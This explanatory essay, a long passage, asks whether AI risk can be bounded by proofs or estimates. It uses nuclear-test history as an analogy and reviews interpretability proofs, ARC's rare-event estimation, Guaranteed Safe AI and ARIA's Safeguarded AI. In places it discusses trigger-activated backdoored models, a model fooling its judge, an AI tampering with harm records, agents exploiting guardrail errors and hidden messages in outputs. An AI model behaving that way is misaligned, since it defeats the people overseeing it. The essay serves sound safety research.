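Nielsen treats the lithium-7 explanation as settled, but the Los Alamos simulations reported in 2024 contradict it. If the simulations are right, Bravo is a poor example of an undiscovered possibility, because the designers knew that compressed fuel burns faster and misjudged how far theirs would compress or burn. But Nielsen's wider argument does not depend on Bravo. He also mentions CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, which are a better example because their makers had not foreseen this chemical effect.

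The essay contains another engineering story that turned out to be wrong. Nielsen had written that square windows caused the crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner. In March 2026 he added a correction, after a reader told him that this was a myth based on a misreading of the accident report. His point about learning from accidents still holds, because the Comet's builders did strengthen the cabin after the crashes. Similarly, Bravo's designers were badly wrong whichever explanation holds, but anyone who wants to learn how to avoid the next error needs to know which explanation is correct.

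Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares use Bravo more cautiously. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, they describe the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in December 1942 under the stands of a university sports ground. It had few visible safety measures. In their view, Chicago was safe because Fermi knew in advance how the pile would behave. Radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold, and he shut the reactor down as planned. The pile's multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons for each old one, was 1.0006. At about 1.0065, the reaction would have run away too fast for anyone to stop.

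The smaller piles that Fermi's team had built showed no such rise, so recording only their heat would have given little warning of it. In a pile with a multiplication factor k below 1, each starting neutron leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in all. That is 10 neutrons at k = 0.9 and 1,000 at k = 0.999, so the count climbs ever more steeply. But its inverse, 1 − k, falls steadily to zero as k approaches 1, and a physicist who plots the inverse can see the critical point coming. Replacing an all-or-nothing score on an AI test with a smooth one uses the same idea. Physicists knew from nuclear theory which quantity to plot, whereas AI developers have to guess which quantity matters for an ability that nobody has yet seen.

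Yudkowsky and Soares concede that Fermi might have been wrong, because nuclear engineers have met surprises. They use Bravo as an example and also give the lithium-7 account. They conclude that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. The 2024 finding contradicts their account of the surprise but strengthens their concession. On the usual account, the physicists could have been right if they had included one more reaction, whereas the newer account is that they had a sophisticated theory, included the important reactions and were still wrong by a factor of 2.5.

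William Ogle had no better theory than the designers, but he protected his crews by allowing for a large error and placing their aircraft for a yield above 15 megatons. His example also weakens the idea that understanding alone prevents disaster.

### When the error comes to light

Bravo's designers learned of their mistake as soon as they measured the explosion, in time to raise their forecast for Romeo. A released AI model can have an ability for years before anyone notices. Wei and colleagues list several prompting methods published in 2022 that drew new abilities out of GPT-3, a 2020 model. One was to have the model work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had meanwhile trained newer versions of GPT-3, and that training probably accounts for some of the gain.

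Users can also add to a model's abilities after its release, whereas a bomb's yield is fixed once it explodes. Nielsen cites an experiment in which a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt fine-tuned an openly available language model for a few hundred dollars, making it much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them when such a result appears.

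In other ways AI developers are better placed than the bomb designers were. They can rerun a model with one setting changed, as OpenAI did with Sol. Los Alamos had one Bravo device, and hundreds of people suffered from its fallout before anybody could study the error. Some faults in a model are also easy to repair. Wang and colleagues removed misalignment caused by training on insecure code by fine-tuning the model on about 200 harmless examples.

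A developer can repair a fault only after finding it. In one of Betley's experiments, the models learned to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's text. They became misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know it could ask thousands of questions and find nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest looking inside the network instead. The toxic-character feature distinguished the misaligned models they studied from the others, and in some cases its activation rose before the models' sampled answers showed any misbehaviour. Wang's team could use it as a warning because they had already found misaligned models to compare with normal ones.

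## Deriving a bound from a network's weights

Tests and forecasts both start from what a model has done. But a developer also has the weights, which determine how the model will respond to every input. In principle, the developer could derive a limit on some behaviour from the weights alone, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller derived a limit on nuclear burning in air from the properties of nuclei. So far researchers have done this only for very small networks.

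### A proof that a tiny network finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 copies of a tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Each copy has about 8,300 weights and was trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the copies were right 99.92% of the time.

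There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, so a computer can run the network on all of them. This proves the network's exact accuracy because it checks every case. But it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the list multiplies the number of cases by 64, so a list of ten numbers would have more than 10¹⁸ cases.

To find a shorter proof, Gross's group used mechanistic interpretability, which means studying a network's weights to work out what procedure it follows. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each input item influences the output. In these networks, a number has about 3.4 times as much influence as a number one smaller. In the list 12, 50, 7, 49, the 50 gets about 77% of the influence, the 49 gets about 23%, and the others get almost none. The network copies each number to its output in proportion to its influence,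 so it outputs the largest, and the order of the list hardly matters.

The output is therefore a blend of what each number contributes. This allowed Gross and colleagues to prove that the network is right on a list if it is right on all of a set of simpler lists made from it. Each simpler list keeps the original's largest and last numbers and contains at most one other value. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴, and a computer can reuse many partial results.

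To shorten the proof further, they stopped checking combinations of three numbers. Instead, they treated all numbers well below the largest alike and assumed the most damaging one was always present.

| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Assume the worst about small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
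| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The refinement in the last two rows addresses a common fault of worst-case reasoning. Suppose one part of a calculation contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always zero. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives 0 and −10, for a total of −10, which would require y to be 0 and 10 at once. Gross and colleagues moved the average effect of the shared quantity from one part to the other before taking worst cases, which doubled the guarantee.

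All these figures are true bounds. An accuracy of at least 95.3% means a failure rate of at most 4.7%, while the real rate was about 0.08%. By the 3/n rule, a tester who saw no mistakes on 64 random lists could claim the same limit, though not with certainty. A limit of 4.7% is far too high for a dangerous behaviour, and the only proof that came close to the real rate was the one that ran the network on every list.

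### Noise that adds up in the worst case

Training also leaves small irregularities in the weights that don't fit any simple explanation. Gross's group calls them noise, and they were the main obstacle to short proofs.

A matrix, or table of numbers, determines how much attention the network gives each input number. The pattern "larger numbers get more attention" accounts for nearly all of this matrix and is about 600 times stronger than the next pattern, so replacing the matrix with that pattern alone causes only a small error. But the matrix is the product of four smaller ones, and multiplying them together takes many operations, so Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each one separately. They then had to assume that the four resulting errors combined in the most harmful way possible. This made the limit on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee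 was worthless. A similar simplification elsewhere in the network gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0.0003%.

Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 small errors, each either +1 or −1. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 100. In the worst case it is 10,000. Anyone writing a proof has to allow for 10,000 unless they can show that the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do. In a network with many layers, the overestimate from one layer also feeds into the next.

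The 1946 calculation had few steps, so it could use pessimistic assumptions at every one and still have a lowest safety factor of 1.6. A large network has so many steps that doing the same would eliminate any safety margin.

Gross's group found that the bound was tighter in networks that followed the simple attention pattern more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks, since a better explanation should lead to a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

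### Heuristic arguments

One way around the noise is to assume the errors are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, which gives an estimated total of 100 instead of 10,000. ARC, which funded Gross's project, has built its research on this idea. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call it the presumption of independence. Someone who knows the probabilities of two events but not how they are related should multiply them to estimate the probability that both happen, and revise the estimate if they later find a connection.

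Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If the two numbers in a pair were independent, both would be prime with a probability of about 1/(ln N)², giving about N/(ln N)² pairs below N, or about 5,200 below a million. But if x is a prime greater than 2, x + 2 is odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Correcting for this and similar effects raises the estimate by about 30%, to 6,900. The true number, 8,169, is higher mainly because the formula uses the density of primes near N, and primes are more common among smaller numbers.

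The same reasoning can fail completely. It also predicts about 5,200 pairs of primes below a million that differ by 1, and infinitely many overall with probability 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. Christiano and colleagues use this case to show that the probabilities in a heuristic argument do not include the chance that somebody has missed a connection. A heuristic argument therefore gives a best estimate, not a bound, even if every other step is rigorous.

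Physicists rely on the same presumption when they treat the speeds of air molecules as unrelated, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did when they calculated how fast nitrogen nuclei would react. Their presumption was safe because many experiments on gases supported it, but nobody has comparable evidence about the insides of a trained network.

Christiano's group wants a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess, whereas a proof checker gives no answer until it has a complete proof. The group listed six properties that such an estimator should have, such as not changing its answer when an argument is repeated, and knew of no program with all six. They also doubt that any estimator could improve with every valid argument, since a true but partial argument can move an estimate away from the truth.

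### A test on rare words

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried the idea on small language models with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code, with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Jones and colleagues had measured the chance that one request would produce a harmful answer. Wu and Hilton instead always took the model's highest-scoring token, so only the input was random. They estimated how often each of eight sources of random input, including strings of hexadecimal digits, jumbled Python code and jumbled Spanish words, would lead the model to produce a particular unlikely token.

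To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs from each source. They then selected 256 tokens that the model produced between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually find no examples of a given token.

They compared two kinds of method:

- **Importance sampling** changes the source of inputs so that the rare token appears often, then corrects for the change. If an input is ten million times likelier under the new source, each success with it counts as one ten-millionth of a success.
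- **Activation extrapolation** uses the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally on the way to an answer. The more sophisticated version records them for ordinary inputs and splits each set into two parts that are uncorrelated with each other. It presumes that the parts are also independent, so that any first part could occur with any second part. With n recorded inputs this gives n² artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the rare token.

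Both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling was the most accurate. The recombination method was second, and a simpler form of extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the token's scores, was barely better than guessing the same number every time. In this test, searching for bad inputs worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity.

Wu and Hilton still prefer to develop the second approach, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find a bad input. They give the example of SHA-256, a standard method of scrambling data into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that output. A model with a well-hidden trigger might be similar. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves well until it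 detects that the year is 2032.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identifies weaknesses in this test. Methods that search for inputs producing a given token often find none for the rarest tokens and estimate their probability as zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring formula cannot handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. The recombination method also tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because two parts can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

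Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If a token's score passes each of nine rising levels with a probability of one in ten, given that it passed the one before, the token appears once in a billion inputs. Their program estimates the probability of each step by nudging simulated activations towards the next level. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. If underestimates were penalized heavily, as they would be in a safety assessment, the recombination method could be the better choice because it tends to guess high. The new method also depends on a fitted description of normal activations, so it still gives a best estimate rather than a bound.

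### Calculating what a random network does

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had a more concrete research aim. Its *Competing with sampling* sets out the conjecture that, for any type of network, a calculation from the weights can be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same computing time, if it is also given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation need not make sense to people and could be as long as the network itself.

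In ARC's simplest example, a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to calculate it, compared with roughly 10¹⁸ to measure it directly. But if the conditions always occurred together, the chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. The smaller number of samples is therefore enough only if there are good grounds for assuming independence.

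By the end of 2025, ARC had matched sampling on several mathematical problems involving random objects. In May 2026 it reported a result for networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). For simple, untrained networks with random weights, the team calculated a network's average output over random inputs without running it on any of them. (The lead author is Wilson Wu. Gabriel Wu wrote the 2024 paper with Hilton.)

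The calculation starts from a known distribution of inputs, a bell curve, and works out how each layer changes it. A layer first takes weighted sums, and the averages and spreads of these sums follow exactly from the weights. It then replaces negative values with zero. For a bell curve centred on zero with spread σ, the average after this step is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The distribution is no longer a bell curve, so Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also keep track of how values vary together and, in the more detailed versions, of how lopsided their joint distribution is. They conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to

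(L/n)^K,

where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the number of units in each layer and K is the level of detail. With 4 layers of 256 units, each extra level of detail should cut the error by a factor of about 64, apart from changes in the constant.

For the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions of the method were around 1,000 times better than sampling in networks with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better in networks with 4. With 8 layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method also estimated rare-event probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take.

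The method has good guarantees only for random networks. Random weights have not been adjusted for any task, so their irregularities mostly cancel, as the presumption of independence requires. Training builds useful connections between the parts of a network that make the presumption fail. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the basic algorithm dates from 2022, and the recent progress came from details that made it more accurate.

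ARC plans to record structure as training creates it and feed that information into the estimates, because the structure might be infeasible to find once training ends. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. A network's weights might hide its workings in the same way.

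A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) admits in an overview of the plan that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has started a public contest with AIcrowd, which runs machine-learning competitions, to improve its estimates. That contest also concerns random networks.

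### A mechanics of learning

Other researchers expect a theory of how trained networks behave, though one that predicts averages. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that the pieces of a theory of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, already exist. They propose calling it learning mechanics and compare it to the branches of physics that describe a gas or a fluid without following every particle. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information, because experimenters can record every weight at every moment of training.

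Their best examples include scaling laws, which forecast a model's average error, and a law about sharpness, the steepness of the valley that training descends. Suppose the error near the bottom of a valley is ½sx², where x is the distance from the bottom and s is the sharpness. Training repeatedly moves x against the slope by a step size η, so each step multiplies x by

1 − ηs.

If the sharpness s is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and every step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments with the simplest training method, the sharpness often rises to about 2/η and stays near there while training continues. With a step size η of 0.01, one can therefore predict a sharpness of about 200 while knowing little about the data. Theory also lets developers tune certain training settings on a small network and then use them on a large one.

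None of these results predicts whether a model will help someone make a weapon. Simon and colleagues say that the emerging theory favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds, and they expect it to fail for many small, handcrafted or special networks. A model secretly trained to misbehave when given a trigger could well be one of these special networks.

Averages were enough in 1946 because no single nucleus could determine whether the air would burn. A dangerous answer from an AI model may depend on one unusual input that has almost no effect on the average. A theory of learning could therefore be as successful as the theory of gases and still not provide the bound a safety assessment needs.

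### How far the methods are from large models

The companies behind the leading models do not publish how many weights those models have. But OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and Kimi K2, released openly by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025, had about a trillion. The other counts in the table are approximate and were calculated from each network's dimensions.

| Network | Weights | What researchers calculated |
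|---|---|---|
| Largest of four numbers (Gross and colleagues) | 8,300 | A proven minimum accuracy |
| Random network with four hidden layers (Wu and colleagues) | 330,000 | An estimate of the average output |
| Four-layer language model (Wu and Hilton) | 60 million | An estimate of how often one token appears |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | Nothing comparable |

Kimi K2 has about 120 million times as many weights as the only network in the table with a proven bound.

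The number of possible inputs has grown even faster than the networks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible requests of 1,000 tokens. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution that gives every possible input some probability. If each input has a probability of at least w, and the total probability of catastrophe is below w, then no input causes a catastrophe. But with 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ inputs, w cannot be larger than 10⁻⁴⁷⁰⁰, and no estimate that small would be credible, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far larger. The method is more useful against a trigger that many inputs share, such as any mention of a certain date, because their probabilities add up.

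*Returning to ARC*, the new executive director's explanation of his return in 2026, calls the organisation's agenda "an ambitious bet". That seems fair, because although the work on random networks is an advance, no published result bounds or reliably estimates a dangerous behaviour in a model that people use.

### Outputs and harm

Even a proof about a full-sized model would cover only its outputs. Arithmetic settles which of four numbers is largest, but whether an answer about chemistry does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, makes the related point that interpretability can help people check and control an AI system's behaviour, but they need other methods to specify what behaviour they want.

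Wu and Hilton answer that formal definitions can cover more than they seem to. To define "buggy code", they suggest showing the model's program to GPT-4, asking whether it contains bugs, and counting it as buggy if the reply ends in yes. Someone could define a harmful answer the same way. The model and its judge would then form one larger network with a yes-or-no output, and the same mathematics would apply. But ARC concedes that a model more capable than its judge could learn to fool the judge. The proof would then be correct, but the model could still be dangerous.

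A better reply is to choose an event, E, that has to happen before the harm can. Then

P(harm) ≤ P(E),

and a bound on E is also a bound on the harm. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller never had to define a catastrophe, because fire could not spread through the air unless the reactions produced more energy than the air lost. For an AI system that might attack other computers by itself, E could be sending any message out of its own machine, which software can detect without judging the system's intentions.

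This works only if the harm requires E, which no analysis of the weights can establish. The 1946 bound on burning, for example, did not cover the carbon-14 that the bombs left in the air. It also works only if the system can do its job without E happening. A chatbot has to send answers to users, and many dangerous answers about chemistry look much like harmless ones, so nobody has yet found a suitable E for that kind of misuse.

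## Deriving a bound from a model of the system's surroundings

Proofs about a network's weights get harder as the network grows. Another proposal is to leave the network opaque and prove limits on what it can do to the things around it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the general form. The 17 authors include Max Tegmark, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

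- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or limits the probability that it does not.

The AI system's outputs take effect only if the verifier has approved them, so nobody has to understand how the network chose them.

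### A pump with a capped motor

Suppose a hospital pump delivers a painkiller, and an AI controller sets the rate from minute to minute. The body clears the drug in proportion to how much is present, so the amount A in the body changes at the rate

dA/dt = u − kA,

where u is the rate of delivery and k measures how fast the patient clears the drug. This equation is the world model. The specification is that A must never exceed 20 mg, because the patient might stop breathing.

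The pump's gears prevent the motor from delivering more than a fixed rate, u_max. If A ever reached u_max/k, the body would be clearing the drug as fast as the pump could supply it. For a patient who starts with none, therefore,

A ≤ u_max/k.

A patient who clears half the drug every 2 hours has a k of about 0.35 per hour. A patient with failing kidneys who takes 5 hours has a k of about 0.14. If no patient takes longer than 5 hours, a cap of 2.5 mg an hour keeps the amount of drug in every patient's body below about 18 mg, whatever the controller does, even if an attacker has reprogrammed it. But the same cap keeps the faster patient below about 7 mg, which may not relieve the pain.

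The 1946 calculation also replaced an unknown with a physical maximum, the largest possible cross section for nitrogen. Both results cover only the harm that the assessors defined. A controller that stops the pump and leaves the patient in agony satisfies the specification. The world model assumes that the bag holds the labelled concentration, and a tenfold mixing error would raise the limit to 180 mg. The controller could also cause harm without using the motor. If it displayed a false reading, a nurse might add an injection by hand, and if the hospital had connected it to a network, it could interfere with other machines.

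Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for mistakes in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A one-in-a-thousand chance of error each minute lowers the guaranteed probability to 24% over the 1,440 minutes of a day.

### Levels of assurance

The framework grades each of the three parts separately, from no assurance at level 0 to the strongest conceivable.

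| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against human-made ones | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
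| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Formal rules written by AI in parts that people audit | The same search, using internal states too |
| 6 | – | Comprehensive hand-written formal rules | Search that would eventually cover every input |
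| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failure is likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The tests in system cards reach about level 4 at best. The pump's proof is at level 10, but its specification is only at level 3. A high level in one column does not make up for a low one in another, because a perfect proof about an unreliable simulator gives little information about the patient.

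People are the hardest part of the surroundings to model. The framework allows a world model to list a set of possible human behaviours without giving their probabilities, and the verifier must check every one. This is the worst-case method again, and it is useful only if the set is small enough that some actions still pass.

### Looking for a maximum

The pump affects the patient's drug level through one channel with a known physical limit. A general-purpose system acts mainly through text and code, whose effects have no such limit. A data centre's power supply caps how much a model can compute, but this doesn't cap the harm it can do, because even a short message can do great damage.

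Engineers can cap how much information a system's output carries. Nora Ammann, another of the 17, explains how in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Suppose the verifier accepts an answer only with a proof that it is correct and a proof that no other answer is. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information and cannot hide a message in its wording. By comparison, a reply of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry about 15,600 bits. A designer can examine both outcomes of the one-bit choice, but the worst case for the longer reply is the worst thing that any text of that length could cause.

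Even the one-bit system needs a good specification, because the only correct answer to a question about a toxin may be dangerous. Also, few tasks have a single provably correct answer. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work has such an answer.

### Trusting the most alarming plausible theory

When nobody knows which world model is right, one option is to keep many candidates, which *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calls theories. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates as observations arrive. Before an AI system acts, a guardrail uses the theories to estimate the chance of harm and rejects the action if that chance is too high.

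Suppose three theories remain. The first has a probability of 90% and implies a 0.1% chance of harm. The second has a probability of 9% and implies a 1% chance, and the third has a probability of 1% and implies a 60% chance. The weighted average is about 0.8%, so a guardrail that compared the average with a 1% limit would allow the action, even though the risk would be 60% if the third theory were true. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest chance of harm implied by any theory that is still plausible.

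To decide which theories are plausible, they rank them from most to least probable and keep a theory if

its probability ≥ α × (the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it).

With α at 5%, the guardrail keeps the second theory and drops the third, so the bound is 1%. With α at 0.5%, it keeps all three and the bound is 60%.

If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the real chance of harm never exceeds the bound, whatever the action and however long the system runs. The proof uses the fact that, under Bayes' rule, observations generated by the true theory have at most a δ chance of ever pushing its probability below δ times its prior. If they never do, its probability stays above α and the guardrail keeps it, so the highest chance of harm given by any kept theory is at least the real one.

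Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from an unchanging source. If the guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, then after enough data that theory predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. They do not calculate how much data is enough, and they consider the independence assumption unrealistic.

Whoever sets α can know the prior of the true theory only if their list of theories is complete. If they spread the prior evenly over 1,024 theories and the true theory is among them, 95% confidence needs an α below about 1 in 20,000. If the true theory is not on the list, its prior is zero, and no α is small enough for the guarantee to hold.

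More data does not fix this. With independent observations, the probabilities settle on the listed theories closest to the truth, but a theory can match almost all the data and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster. Lord Kelvin could have compared a thousand cooling histories for the Earth, and none would have included radioactive heat. Bengio and colleagues hope to use partial theories, so that no single theory has to be complete and correct, but they leave this as an open problem.

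The data also record only measured harm. A theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm make the same predictions while the recording works, so no amount of data from that period can separate them. With a small enough α, the guardrail should keep both theories. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simple game where the true theory was always among the candidates. An agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, and the game ended in an explosion if a payoff was too high. Over 10,000 games per setting, the guardrail with α close to 1 rejected few actions, and explosions were common. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent survived but earned little. Intermediate values of α did roughly as well as averaging over the theories. Even a guardrail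 that knew the true theory had many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

For a real system, a neural network would probably have to approximate the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

### Russell's case for a number

Russell and his co-authors argue that AI systems in safety-critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. Above some level of capability or risk, the developer should have to show that the system is safe, rather than regulators having to show that it is dangerous.

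They do not think tests alone can show that a system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their historical example is bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas fewer than 0.4% of modern bridges, designed with much deeper theory, fail per decade.

A numerical bound would also let the public take part in the decision. A government could set how many accidents of a given size it will accept each year, and outsiders could challenge the assumptions behind a developer's claim to meet that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect costs to fall, since developers could reuse a specification and verification method for each new model.

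In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The comparison supports requiring a bound more than it supports deriving one from a model of the system's surroundings. Drug regulators rely mainly on clinical trials, which give statistical limits like the 3/n rule, and nobody derives a drug's safety from a complete model of the body.

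### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's main objection is that a proof applies to a model, not to the world. Engineers verified software on the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, but their proof did not cover the landing or even a short circuit in the lander's computer. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions well enough to predict physical outcomes.

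Ammann replies that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. A model that only puts an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature. Engineers can also monitor a running system and switch to a simpler backup controller when observations depart from the model. One design checks only that the backup could still recover control after the next two steps, which is much easier than proving that the main controller will always be safe.

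This answer works well for pumps and power grids but much less well for people, because a set of behaviours wide enough to be sound may include a disaster after almost any message. Another commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that useful approximations of this kind are feasible. Ammann partly agrees. She does not think the approach suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

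Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could make complicated plans that work, and that if it could, accurate world models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form that nobody can audit. A safety model also has to cover every plan the system might try, while the system needs only one that works.

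Dickson's other main objection is that nobody can write a specification covering every way a stretch of DNA could hurt people, or every way a chatbot's answer could mislead them. He argues that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann proposes an easier check, which is whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies, and she admits that the check is beyond current capabilities.

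In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals in this area require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Even a perfect check for entry into human cells would miss viruses that destroy crops and DNA that lets bacteria make a toxin. A narrower specification is far more practical. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of those pathogens but no simulation of the body.

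Russell helped develop a different approach to the specification, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an AI system share a goal that only the person knows, so the system does best by asking, watching and accepting correction. The approach still needs a reliable model of how people's behaviour reveals what they want, and Dickson's first objection can be raised against that model.

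In his criticism, Dickson describes the framework's supporters as promising a failure rate of 0%, which is a stronger claim than the framework makes. Agustin Martinez Suñe answered that a specification can allow a small probability of harm, and Ammann lists proofs of an upper bound among the acceptable guarantees.

Dickson also expects AI to help with writing proofs much sooner than with modelling the world. Ammann thinks AI assistants can speed up the modelling too, by suggesting parts of a model and finding counterexamples, while people check the result.

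### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, an attempt to build these tools. Dalrymple started the programme, and Ammann now directs it. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027.

In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that ARIA's original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely.

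The change began in late 2025, when Dalrymple was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. He told ARIA (2025) that he would more likely than not have selected nobody, because he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same abilities soon. ARIA cancelled that part and moved £18 million to the mathematical tools. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. This affects the whole approach, because a gatekeeper cannot protect against someone who can run the same model without it.

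Software is a better starting point than a hospital or a power grid because engineers have the exact text of the program they want to verify. In the best demonstration Ammann cites, from an earlier American military programme, verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people aboard. Writing the proofs behind such components has taken experts enormous effort. ARIA is betting that AI can now write them, and is funding eight projects with £22 million to test this on targets that range from the code on Android devices to software for containing AI agents.

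Work on physical systems is less advanced. A team called SAILS has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain, built mathematical models of how it works, and begun building and testing systems with industrial partners. In May 2026, Ammann described the programme's demonstrations as still to come, with delivery due by the end of 2027.

She also expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check very carefully. Dickson's complaint is similar, and it applies even to software, because a proof about a program relies on the hardware working as described. Attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.
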